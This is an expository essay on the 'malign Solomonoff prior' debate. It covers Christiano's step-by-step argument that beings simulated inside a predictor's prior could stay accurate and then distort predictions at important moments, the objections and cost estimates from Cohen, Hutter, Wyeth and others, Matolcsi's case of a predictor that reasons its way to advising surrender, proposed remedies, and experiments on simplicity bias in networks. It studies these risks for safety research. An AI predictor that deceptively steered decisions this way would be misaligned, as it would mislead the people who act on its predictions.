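| Everything a person senses in 80 years | 10^16 bits | An assumed rate of 10^7 bits per second |
| The state of every electron on Earth, written out | 10^51 bits | The number of electrons, at very roughly one bit each |
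| The laws of the universe | Perhaps a few hundred bits | A guess |
| The kind of observer, with its reading rule | Under a few thousand bits for a simple computer, 10^8 for a human | A guess for the computer, the amount of functional DNA for the human |
| Which observer of that kind | Probably large, no figure given | A guess |

Only the number of electrons is close to a measurement. It is enough to rule out a model that describes the Earth piece by piece, which would be 35 orders of magnitude longer than the data it had to explain. The figure for the length of the physical laws is much less certain, because physicists don't yet have a complete theory to measure.

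Picking one person out of eight billion takes only 33 bits, so it may seem odd that the place should be expensive. The reason is quantum randomness. The laws don't determine when a radioactive atom decays, and a complete description has to specify how every such event that affected her turned out. Steiner reckons that a few years of listening to a Geiger counter would supply 10^8 bits of this kind. (A model that gives such events probabilities instead of listing them pays for them in log loss.)

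*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which presents a theory of learners that are part of the world they model, also says the reading rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. If these guesses are even roughly right, most of a world model's length specifies how the world connects to the data, and very little describes the world itself.

Whether a world model saves an imitator more bits than its description takes depends on how much data the imitator has. Over a lifetime of sense data, a model with a description of 10^8 bits would save many times that number. But the imitator of a commuter sees only one choice a day, or about 29,000 choices in 80 years. Even a perfect world model could save only 29,000 bits over the coin model on that record, far fewer than the 10^8 bits needed to describe it. For a language model trained on trillions of words, 10^8 bits is small compared with the data.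 The claim that good predictors need complete world models is therefore false for the commuter's imitator, but could be true for the language model.

### Christiano's argument step by step

Christiano's 2016 essay asks what else a prior must contain if it is broad enough to contain the true world. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. The imitator gives some weight to every program, up to at least the length of the true world model.
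2. Some of these programs describe other universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in a few of them.
3. Some of the beings discover that their laws are simple. They infer that predictors elsewhere may be giving weight to programs that read data out of their universe.
4. They choose a spot that a short reading rule might read. There they write out the kind of record that an important predictor elsewhere might be trying to continue.
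5. The imitator drops every program that doesn't match its record. Broadcasts that happen to match it survive.
6. At a moment that matters, the beings write something that the demonstrator would not do. If their programs together outweigh the true model, the imitator predicts it.

The first two steps depend on the breadth of the prior, and the fifth on retrodiction. Retrodiction rules out nearly all the other universes, including nearly all the broadcasts. It can't rule out those that match the past data, and it gives the beings a reason to be accurate until a moment of their choosing.

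The argument uses a wider range of models than good prediction seems to require. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, a good predictor must consider many complex models of this world. Step 2 also requires models of other worlds, which run for billions of simulated years before anything in them resembles the commuter. The Solomonoff prior contains both kinds of model because it contains every program. A smaller set of models could include many of this world and none of other worlds.

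The predictions would have to matter to somebody. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which they would. A person will spend a year in a sealed room thinking about a problem, and others use a predictor to learn now what she will have written by the end. If they act on the predicted text, whoever controls the prediction controls what they do.

Xu argues that a hostile program can be accurate for years and then err without containing an explicit exception, because it contains a universe whose beings work out the plan for themselves. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that stays accurate. The objection did hold for the commuter who reverses her habit, where the date and the exception took about 20 extra bits. In the hostile program, the number of bits the plan adds depends on how unlikely it is. If one civilisation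 in a thousand would carry it out, it adds about 10 bits.

Xu also explains how the shortest program for making a prediction could go through another universe. In a version of the programming language Python where programmers had to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks, the shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add one command, with its letters repeated, to run it. Similarly, if our universe is awkward to describe in the imitator's language and another universe is not, the shortest program might go through the other one.

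Xu estimates how short such a universe could be using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He allows about 6 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for the reading rule, for a total of 16 bytes, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he thinks the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, because Xu, who says he is no expert, is guessing that intelligent life would ever develop from a pattern that fits in an 8-by-8 square.

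Even a large lead would not last for ever. Suppose the hostile models start 30 bits ahead, and each time they err they give a probability of one in 1,000 to what the demonstrator actually does. Each error costs them about 10 bits, so three errors use up the lead. One critic of the argument concludes from Solomonoff's bound that enough data must eventually remove the hostile models' influence. Christiano replies that they could err only on important decisions where nobody ever learns the right answer, or where one error is enough. (Queries help here, because they let the demonstrator answer before anyone acts.)

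### Whether the detour saves any bits

A universe with inhabitants may be short to describe, but the program also has to output this commuter's record and no other. Cohen and Hutter point out that this is just as hard for the inhabitants as for the imitator. If picking her out takes 10^8 bits, then inhabitants who choose an observer at random will choose her with probability 2^(−10^8). They read Christiano's essay as treating the bits needed to pick her out as an opportunity for the hostile models, and they call this a mistake because the imitator and the hostile models need the same number of bits.

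Christiano answers that the beings would target only predictors whose decisions are important and open to influence, which narrows the search. By Xu's rough figures, perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the beings' own universe, which saves them 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in 1,000 is important, that saves another 10 bits.

The saving could be far larger for an unusual user. Steiner supposes that exactly one person in the history of the universe consults a Solomonoff predictor. An ordinary world model still needs all the information that distinguishes her from everyone else, whereas beings who look only for users of such predictors find her almost at once. He concludes that her prediction would be manipulated. If everyone like her consulted one, searching for users would save nothing, and the hostile models would probably lose because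 their descriptions must also include the beings.

Cohen and Hutter's main reply takes all this into account. Whatever distribution over important and exploitable worlds the beings sample from, a program could sample from it directly. The hypotheses "beings broadcast data from an important world" and "the data come from an important world" shorten the description of where the data come from by the same amount, but the second doesn't have to describe the beings. It should therefore be shorter, and it contains no one who could distort the data later.

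Christiano doubts that a program that samples important worlds directly would be shorter than one that relies on beings with goals of their own. The direct program has to define an important decision in code, while the beings will work that out without instructions. Cohen responded by guessing how many bits each part of the two routes would take. He gave each guess as a range, and thought there was an even chance that his guess would fall within it if he spent an hour on it.

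| What has to be specified | Cohen's guess (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent beings arise | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they can act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to match important records | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later decide to distort the data | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the route through the beings** | **96** | |
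| **Sampling important records directly** | **30** | **18–100** |

On these guesses the direct route is 66 bits shorter, so it gets about 70 billion billion times the weight. Christiano objected that the guesses in the first three rows were too high, because a program could instead search many possible worlds for whatever signal intelligent beings would find easiest to leave for it, as someone might scan a desert for large drawings on the ground. Cohen agreed that this would take considerably fewer bits, and lowered his guess for the third row to 25. His first impression was that a program that searches for such signals and one that searches for important data would differ in length by only 8 to 15 bits.

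Neither of them could check these numbers, and the ranges are wide enough that either route could win. Cohen and Hutter's reply seems right in principle, because leaving out the beings can help only if their contribution has a short description. But nobody has written the program that defines an important decision, so its length is unknown.

### Wyeth's change of mind

Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should also believe it about our own lives. Wyeth (2025) reports having held a similar view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. On that view, if a good predictor concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps we should conclude the same, and the prior is not under attack.

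Wyeth gave this up because a Solomonoff predictor does not start with an assumption we take for granted, that it is running on a computer somebody made. Under its prior, the data could come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so a model in which they come from a robot's sensors needs extra bits to specify that. A model containing beings who care only about influencing decision-makers provides that fact without the extra bits. We already know that anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it, so we don't need such beings to explain that fact. The predictor may therefore assign these beings a higher probability than we should.

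The beings could also have an advantage in numbers. Wyeth quotes an argument by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Suppose an advanced civilisation runs a trillion physical reconstructions of a planet, and each is as easy to locate in its universe as the original planet is in ours. Each then has about the same weight as the original, so together they have about a trillion times as much, an advantage of about 40 bits. The argument assumes that civilisations often want to run such reconstructions and are able to.

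Wyeth has doubts about this. The other universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and offer a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants would have to care very much about universes they can never visit. The lead would also shrink with time, because simple descriptions pick out only a limited number of moments, and a predictor that keeps expecting interference at those moments learns from each one that passes without any. Wyeth concludes that the argument isn't obviously flawed, but that the prior probably isn't hostile in practice.

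### Whether the beings could know where to write

Cohen made a separate objection in 2021, based on how a program produces its output. The program can be thought of as a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It simulates the beings' universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on an output tape that it can never read. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so no experiment the beings perform can reveal what is on it.

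For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, another machine that is just as simple writes a 0 there. Cohen gives the example of a machine with ten internal states and 80 output instructions. Each instruction has three possibilities, so there are 3^80 combinations, or about 10^38. The beings can learn everything about the physics of their world and still have no idea which combination is the real one. Writing a message at a spot that seems simple to them would be a pure guess, and Cohen doubts that rational beings would devote much to it.

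Christiano answered that the same problem applies to the true world model. The people who set up a camera on Earth, or a file of bus rides, also knew nothing about the output instructions of the machine that describes our universe. The outcome depends on whether a randomly chosen reading rule is more likely to read that file than something the beings have prepared. The beings can prepare many things at once, and Christiano's examples include star-sized clumps of matter, particle collisions of unprecedented energy and a quadrillion cameras.

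He also pointed out that a wrong guess does the beings little harm. Suppose they write out the commuter's record and then the false action they want the imitator to predict. If the machine turns out to swap 0 and 1, their output won't match her record and the imitator will drop that program, leaving only programs where the beings guessed right.

This seems to be a good answer to the argument from the symmetry between 0 and 1. The symmetry means that the beings can't change what a typical program outputs next, but they only need to influence the programs that match, and the imitator has already discarded the typical ones. Cohen conceded that by writing a particular string in their world, the beings could make the output slightly more likely to contain that string, though he still expected their influence to be extremely limited.

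Christiano thought the beings had one real disadvantage. They appear late in the history of a large universe, where there is more interesting data to choose from, so a rule that selects interesting data is less likely to select their message. He thought this effect was small, but nobody has calculated it.

The burden on the beings matters less than one might expect. If there is only a 1% chance that they carry out the plan, their programs lose about 7 bits. In Christiano's illustration, if hostile models outweigh the true one by 1,000 to 1, halving their weight reduces their share only from 99.9% to 99.8%. This argument works only if hostile models start with a large lead, which is the point in dispute.

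### What a real computer could contain

All these estimates concern the exact Solomonoff prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate this prior more and more closely. Practical learners might therefore seem to inherit its hostile models in a milder form.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist disputes this in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). The beings can influence the exact prior, but they live inside a computer program and no program can compute that prior, so they can't simulate its users to work out what they are doing. At best they can simulate people who use a practical approximation. People who design a predictor for practical use will favour fast programs, because they don't want to wait for a program to simulate a universe. The beings' universe is a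 very slow program, so they have no influence over these predictors.

A second difficulty arises if the approximation does include the beings' universe. To see how the predictor will behave, the beings have to simulate a world that contains the predictor, which in turn runs their own universe. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, so their simulation may not reach the moment when the predictor reads their message until long after that moment has passed for them.

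In reply, a commenter compared the beings to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess whom the government will trust, and adjust her advice accordingly, without building a copy of the government. On this view, the beings don't need an exact simulation either. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations fail completely however small the neglected detail is. For example, a theory of air flow that ignores the thin layer of slow air next to a wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. A theory that lets the beings compute the uncomputable may be wrong in the same way.

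The objection is strong against beings who have to be run, but weaker against a learner that only thinks about them. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the case almost without the Solomonoff prior. In his story, humanity asks a superhuman and honest predictor whether, in ten years, its President will approve of having gone to war with some aliens or of having given in to them. By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. But the predictor reasons that simulations of such a decisive moment could vastly outnumber the real one, so it is probably in a simulation. It also reasons that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to ours, and would make the President regret the war. It therefore predicts that the President will approve of giving in.

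Kosoy made a similar point in a review of Xu's post. In her view, the danger requires a preference for simple explanations, models that refer directly to the learner's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators elsewhere are likely to want. A neural network might one day have all of these.

This version of the argument does not rely on the breadth of the prior, since a single model that reasons about cosmology would be enough. But it requires a strong assumption about what that model would conclude. Matolcsi thinks part of the problem comes from asking for probabilities at all. Decisions in the real world affect far more than decisions in a short simulation, so on this view people should weight each possibility by how much their decisions would affect if it were true. This advice applies to people who use a prediction, but an imitator trained on log loss still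 has to output unweighted probabilities. Matolcsi, Steiner and Christiano all expect hostile models in the Solomonoff prior to matter little in practice, at least for now.

### Kosoy's split prior

If the hostile models' advantage lies in being easy to locate and read, one remedy is to stop charging so much for reading rules. Kosoy proposed a prior that treats the laws and the reading rule differently. It generates a model in four steps:

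1. Draw a program for the laws from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Draw a number n from a simple distribution with a very high average.
3. Draw a finite automaton with n internal states at random. (A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed amount of memory that reads one symbol at a time.)
4. Feed the output of the program into the automaton, and use what comes out as the predicted record.

The laws then have to be short but can take unlimited time to run, while the reading rule can be long but has to run quickly. Kosoy reasoned that the length allowed is enough for the true model's awkward reading rule, so the hostile models gain little from having a neat one. She granted that the new prior differs from the old one only by a constant factor, but added that the hostile models' advantage is also a constant factor.

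Christiano had considered something similar and found a way around it. A giant universe could run every possible computation, and the simple reading rule could then pick out the one that the attacker wants. Kosoy replied that picking it out would carry a large penalty. The chance that a random automaton with m states contains a particular rule with n states is about m^(−n). For a rule with 100 states and an automaton with a million, that is about 2^(−1993), far smaller than the 2^(−100) that a simplicity prior would assign to 100 bits. The same arithmetic would seem to make any particular honest rule improbable as well. Kosoy offered the proposal as a sketch that still needed a theorem.

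Christiano also worried that some attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought that most flaws would help the true model about as much as the hostile models. She later argued that infra-Bayesian physicalism does better because its models don't need a reading rule. Christiano agreed that this removes one of the hostile models' advantages, but thought they would still benefit from concentrating on important decisions.

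Xu describes a remedy aimed at that second advantage, in which the designers let some precise detail of history determine the language they use to measure description length. Beings who want to know which version of the prior to target would then have to simulate that history exactly, which might take more computation than the influence is worth.

### A narrower set of models

Designers could also exclude models of other universes. Limiting description length is the most obvious way to do this, and probably the worst. If the hostile models are shorter than the true world model, any limit strict enough to exclude them also excludes the true one.

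Designers also cannot exclude every model that contains intelligent beings, because the commuter and the bus drivers whose strike makes her walk are intelligent beings.

A limit on running time is more promising, because simulating any universe from its beginning takes an enormous number of steps. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggests giving equal weight to all programs below some fixed length and running time. The resulting predictor is computable and still satisfies a version of Solomonoff's bound relative to any program within the limits. Another commenter points out that a program simulating our own universe would nearly always exceed these limits. The program that predicts best might then be some efficient general-purpose predictor, with assumptions and perhaps goals that nobody has examined. Xu reports a related worry that the fastest way to solve a problem may be to run a search, and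 that what the search finds could be hostile.

A milder option is the speed prior, which in Xu's description adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs for 10^60 steps is penalized by only about 200 bits, far fewer than the 10^8 bits it may take to locate one observer. The penalty would matter if hostile and true models differed by only tens of bits, as Cohen's guesses suggest, but a true model that simulates the universe from its beginning would receive a similar penalty.

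Removing the simulated universes leaves models of her behaviour and approximate models of her surroundings. The first commenter argues that little is lost, since most of science outside particle physics consists of finding good approximations. Predicting how a bus strike affects commuters requires knowing about buses and unions, not the positions of electrons.

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach offers a more formal way to leave things out of a model. An ordinary model has to choose one probability distribution, but an infra-Bayesian model can specify a set of them. The podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022) gives the example of a sequence in which the learner has no good model of every second symbol. An ordinary model might treat those symbols as fair coin tosses and be wrong, because only a third of them are ones. A model that allows a range of probabilities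 for them can still be right. Similarly, an imitator of the commuter could predict her behaviour on ordinary days and leave open what she does in a crisis.

How much accuracy an imitator loses depends on what its approximations miss. Suppose there is one bus strike in ten years, or about 2,500 working days, and it lasts a day, on which it rains. A model of her habits gives walking a probability of 0.1, and a model that accounts for strikes gives it 0.9. If she walks, the first model's log loss is 3.2 bits higher that day, which averages to about 0.0013 bits per working day. Anyone comparing the models by average log loss would hardly notice the difference. On the strike day, though, the first model's prediction is confident and wrong, and an imitator that acted on it would send her to wait for a bus that isn't running.

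Narrowing the set of models would help against Christiano's original argument. It could reduce average accuracy very little for an imitator of ordinary behaviour, but would reduce it more for a system that has to predict people in circumstances they have never faced. Christiano also objects to removing hostile models by hand. He argues that if a learner's best model is a being much cleverer than the learner itself, the learner was already using its computing power poorly, and deleting that model makes it weaker still. He would prefer a learner that detects for itself whatever such a being would notice.

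## Experiments on the priors that neural networks carry

A neural network has a prior even though nobody specifies one, and researchers can measure it for very small networks. A network's outputs depend on its parameters, which are numbers that start at random values and change during training. Each setting of the parameters makes the network compute one function, meaning a fixed output for every possible input. Researchers can draw many random settings and record which function each one produces. The share of draws that produce a given function is the network's prior weight for that function before training.

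### Random parameters and simple functions

Suppose the commuter's choice depends entirely on seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is raining and whether she has a heavy bag. There are 2^7 = 128 combinations of these facts, so a deterministic model of her is a list of 128 choices. There are 2^128 such lists, or about 3 × 10^38. If all were equally likely, someone drawing lists at random would almost certainly never see the same one twice.

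In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tried up to ten billion random parameter settings in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Some functions appeared many times. On the curve that fits their results, the most common function takes about 1% of all draws and the tenth most common about 0.1%. If the curve continues down to the rarest function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws reveal little about functions rarer than one in ten billion.

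All the common functions were simple. The researchers used a Lempel-Ziv measure of complexity, which goes through the list of 128 answers and, roughly, counts how often a new pattern turns up. "Always the bus" scores very low, and a list of coin tosses scores high. A function f with complexity K(f) had a probability of at most about

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on the function. This has the same form as a simplicity prior. Complexity measured by the size of the smallest logical formula for the function also went with low probability.

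A rough explanation is that a simple function leaves many parameters free to vary without changing any answer, so many settings produce it. Hutter's padded programs work the same way because a short program leaves more bits for padding. The mathematical result behind the formula proves only that if some functions are far more common than others, the common ones must be simple. The experiment was needed to show that some functions are in fact far more common.

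### Weakening the bias

Networks might favour simple functions and yet predict well for some other reason. Testing this requires changing this bias and seeing whether the predictions get worse. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found a way to do this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023). The final version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025.

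They used ten-layer networks with tanh activations and varied the standard deviation of the random starting parameters from 1 to 8. Larger standard deviations gave a weaker bias towards simple functions. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until it made no errors, tested it on the other 64, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts.

About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any given 64 answers. A learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other 64. The network with a spread of 8 made far more errors than the one with a spread of 1 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when the target was very complex.

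Even with its weaker bias, the network with a spread of 8 gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This wasn't enough, because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. Suppose a network's prior weight for a function falls like 2^(−0.9K). A 20-bit function then has 2^72 times the weight of a 100-bit function, but there are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions. The 100-bit functions together therefore have 256 times the total weight of the 20-bit ones, and the network will usually end up with a complex function.

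With a spread of 1, the prior weight of each function fell as complexity increased, at almost exactly the rate at which the number of functions rose, so each level of complexity had a similar total weight. The strong preference for simplicity therefore did not rule out complex functions as a group, even though each one had only a minute prior weight. This is a measured case of something the second step of Christiano's argument seems to depend on.

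Under a much stronger preference for simplicity, with weight falling like 2^(−2K), all the 100-bit functions together would have only 2^−80 times the weight of all the 20-bit ones. Mingard and colleagues couldn't strengthen the bias of their networks by much, so this calculation remains untested. The closest they came was discarding every function above a chosen level of complexity. When this cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. A cap exactly at the target's complexity gave the fewest errors. As the cap rose further, the random learner's error grew steadily, while the error of the network with a spread of 1 hardly changed.

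Training adjusts the parameters step by step until the answers fit, rather than drawing them at random, so its results might not follow the prior. To check this, the researchers multiplied the prior weight at each level of complexity by an estimate of how well the best functions at that level fit the data. For three different targets, the product predicted fairly accurately how complex the functions found by training would be. At least in this small system, then, training behaves much like Bayes' rule applied to the prior in the random parameters.

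They saw similar effects in networks that learned from 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. A wider spread led to more errors. When they mislabelled a quarter or half of the digit images, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased network lost much of its advantage. These systems were too large for the full Bayesian calculation.

The resemblance to the Solomonoff prior is suggestive, but Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the connection might be "superficial or profound". A Lempel-Ziv score is also a rough substitute for description length, since the binary digits of pi would score as highly complex even though a short program can print them.

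### Networks trained on random programs

A trained network also applies a prior to each new record, and this prior comes largely from its training data. In the training scheme that Li and Teng describe, the network's predictions should match those of a Bayes mixture whose prior weights are the proportions in the data. Researchers can check this wherever they can calculate the mixture exactly.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, did so with sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols just before it. For example, a commuter might take the bus with a probability of 0.9 after any day on which she walked, while after a day on the bus her choice also depends on the day before that. An efficient algorithm computes the exact mixture for such sequences. The largest transformers, the type of network behind today's language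 models, matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. The largest LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory, very nearly matched it too.

All the training sequences were 256 symbols long. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. An exact Bayes mixture only gets better as the sequence grows, so the transformers had learned to imitate one only at the lengths seen in training.

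The researchers then trained networks on the output of random programs, written in a tiny language with seven instructions. Without any limits on the programs, this procedure would draw sequences from the Solomonoff prior, but each program could run for at most 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print 256 symbols. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions, so the researchers compared each network's log loss with a loose upper bound based on the length of the program that produced each sequence. Every network had a lower loss than this bound, even though none of them saw the programs. Their excess loss was higher for longer programs, as one would expect from Solomonoff's bound.

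The 1,000-step limit also keeps simulated universes out of the training data, so there is no obvious reason why a network trained this way would give weight to the hostile models those universes might contain.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training transformers on random programs helped them with 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and found a small gain in accuracy. They point out that random programs need not resemble the tasks people care about, whereas books and conversations come from people. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but the chance of sampling one that does is negligible.

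A network can match the mixture on average and still make the large errors on rare cases that Li and Teng warn about. Suppose one imaginary commuter in a million starts her record with a certain odd week. A network matches the mixture perfectly, except that for 1,000 days after that week it gives the bus a probability of one half, so its predictions for her are worthless for almost three years. This adds at most one bit a day to its loss on her record. Averaged over all the commuters, that is at most 0.001 bits each for the whole period, which no benchmark would detect.

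They prove that the extra squared error from such imperfections stays tiny if one averages over all models in proportion to their prior weights. Designers can protect a rare group by including more of it in the training data, but only if they have thought of that group. If a group makes up 1% of the data, the guarantee for its average member depends on that 1%, however rare the group is in the world.

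### From recalling the training tasks to handling new ones

An imitator will also have to predict people who weren't in its training data. Suppose a network has trained on long records of just two commuters, who take the bus with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 whatever the weather. It must then predict a third, who has taken the bus on five days out of ten. A Bayes mixture of the two known commuters assigns a 95% probability to her being the first one, and predicts the bus with probability 0.24. After 50 bus rides in 100 days, the probability that she is the first commuter is almost 1, and the prediction falls to 0.20. A mixture with a uniform prior over all possible probabilities of taking the bus predicts 0.5 both times.

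The mixture of known commuters has the lowest possible loss on the training data, but a well-trained network doesn't always end up imitating it. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that this depends on how many tasks the training data contain. Each task had its own hidden weights, and each answer was a weighted sum of eight numbers plus some noise. A transformer saw up to 16 examples from a single task and had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The researchers could calculate two ideal predictors, one a mixture over the training tasks alone and the other a mixture over all possible tasks, which here is a standard method called ridge regression.

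| Distinct tasks in training | Behaviour of the main network | Effect of more training on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 64 | Matches the mixture over its training tasks, and does badly on new ones | Moves it closer to that mixture |
| From about 64 to 16,384 | In between | Moves it closer to the mixture over its training tasks, at least from 1,024 tasks upwards |
| 32,768 or more | Close to ridge regression, and handles new tasks almost perfectly | Moves it closer to ridge regression |

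The effect of further training changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. With 32,768 tasks, the network saw each one about 3,900 times, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn them individually. For a smaller network, the change came between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With formulas of 16 or 32 numbers instead of eight, the threshold rose from roughly 16,000 tasks to 33,000 and 66,000 respectively. This increase is slower than that in the number of tasks needed to cover the range of possible formulas, which grows exponentially.

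Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian because, above the threshold, the network had a higher training loss than the mixture over its training tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that the behaviour is Bayesian if a preference for simplicity is included. A predictor that recalls its training tasks has to store all of them, so its description gets longer with each task, whereas a predictor for all possible tasks needs only a description of how tasks arise, which stays the same length.

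Their model treats the network as a weighted average of these two predictors. Up to constant factors, the logarithm of the odds in favour of recall is

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − (K_recall^β − K_general^β),

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is the average loss that recall saves on the training data, and each K is a description length, estimated by compressing the predictor's code and data. The numbers α, β and γ come from fitting the model to the network's behaviour. This is close to the earlier formula for two models of a commuter, in which a longer model leads by gn − k bits. The main difference is that evidence builds up more slowly than the data. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would provide only twice as much evidence.

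Early in training the second term dominates, and the network behaves like the general predictor. With more training the first term can overtake it, and the network switches to recall. Each additional task makes recall longer to describe, which delays the switch. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the training needed, even if recall still reduced the loss by the same amount.

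The model fitted well when Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on regression, a classification task and drawing coloured balls from urns, which is like predicting commuters who each have fixed probabilities. They fitted the three numbers to part of the results from 11 training runs at a time, and the model also predicted the rest. In the regression task, it accounted for about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. But two predictors may not be enough for every task. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a network that ended up with an unexpected hybrid of recall and learning from context, where one strategy helped the other to develop.

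Wurgaft and colleagues report that even with very many tasks, further training slowly moves a network towards recall, whereas Raventós and colleagues saw it move away. The disagreement may make little difference in practice, because on either account a network trained on enough tasks can keep handling new ones for a very long time. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, recall might never take over if it barely reduces the loss.

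These results help explain how an imitator could give weight to many models without describing each one separately. A rule that generates every possible commuter can be much shorter than a list of several thousand particular ones. A preference for simplicity then favours the broader set of models, at least when the people in the training data vary in a way that is simple to describe.

### Many functions and a soft preference

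Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, turns this into general advice that a learner should be able to represent almost any function but have a soft preference for simple ones. One of his examples fits a curve to points using a polynomial with powers up to x^15, which can follow nearly any set of points, including their noise. Wilson adds a penalty that gets heavier for higher powers, so the curve uses them only when fitting the data requires it. Over 100 fits each, on three problems and with various amounts of data, the penalized polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and a 15th-power polynomial without the penalty.

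The mathematical support is a guarantee that applies to all models at once. With probability 1 − δ, each model's error rate on new cases is at most

error rate on past cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the model's description length in bits and n is the number of past cases. For 99% confidence, a 1,000-bit model gets within 5.9 percentage points after 100,000 cases, and a million-bit model after 100 million. The total number of models doesn't appear in the formula, so adding complex ones costs the simple ones nothing. Nor does the true model have to be among them. For a neural network, one can use the size of its compressed file as an upper limit on K, and Wilson cites informative guarantees of this kind for networks with billions of parameters. But the basic guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as past ones.

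The experiment with capped complexity supports Wilson. A learner with no preference among functions needed the cap, but it made almost no difference to a network with a strong preference for simple ones. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, similarly argues that soft constraints do more than hard limits to determine what large networks learn.

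The network with a spread of 8 also allowed every function and softly preferred simple ones, by a factor of 10^25, but it still did badly. So the soft preference Wilson advises also has to be strong enough to keep pace with the growth in the number of functions. The task experiments also show that the preference can outweigh some loss on the training data, and doesn't only decide between functions that fit equally well.

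Wilson also suggests that giving a network far more parameters than it needs can create a soft preference for simplicity. The evidence is mixed. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that did best on new cases had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks with wider layers penalised complexity less and switched to recall more readily. Raventós and colleagues found that extra capacity raised the number of tasks their smaller network needed, but widening the layers of their main network did not.

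### The wrong simple rule

The preference for simplicity also depends on how the network is built and trained, so it is risky to speak of a single prior shared by all neural networks. The spread of the starting parameters hardly affects this preference in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, but affects it greatly in networks with tanh units. With weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, Raventós and colleagues' network needed fewer training tasks before it began to handle new ones, though its predictions also got worse. Transformers and LSTMs trained on the same sequences continued longer ones differently.

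Some of these preferences aren't well described as simplicity. The reply in the linguistics debate names two that seem to suit human language, one for patterns among nearby items and one for functions whose output rarely changes when a single input does. An imitator with the first preference would quickly learn that the commuter walks on the day after a long bus ride, but might take much longer to learn that she visits her parents on the same date every year.

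Even where the bias favours simple functions, the simplest function that fits may be the wrong one. Suppose the commuter takes the bus when it is wet, windy or icy, and nearly all such mornings in the records fall in winter. "The bus in winter, walking in summer" is shorter than her real rule and makes few errors. A network that learns this shorter rule will do well on test data from the same years, but in a stormy July it will predict that she walks when she takes the bus.

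*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should distrust simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to solve such problems and engineers have struggled with them for decades, so a trivial solution that appears to work probably relies on a superficial feature of the data. The paper proposes training a small network first. If that network succeeds at a problem that ought to be hard, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

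This test is reasonable for recognising objects in photographs, which we know is hard. It is less clear how to apply it to people, because some human behaviour really is simple. A small network that predicts a commuter's behaviour well may just have learned her habit.

### From seven inputs to a person

Sampling random parameters can measure a function's prior weight only if the function is common enough to turn up. Ten billion draws can detect weights down to about 2^−33. The debate about imitators concerns models of people with weights of 2^−1000 or far less, and no feasible number of draws would produce one. We can only estimate their weights from the extrapolated curve, which comes from a network whose functions can each be written as a list of 128 answers.

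In the Boolean experiments, the researchers also chose the target, so they knew how complex it was. The bias helped greatly with simple targets and very little with complex ones. Its value to an imitator therefore depends on how complex a person's behaviour is on the same scale, which nobody knows and these experiments can't show.

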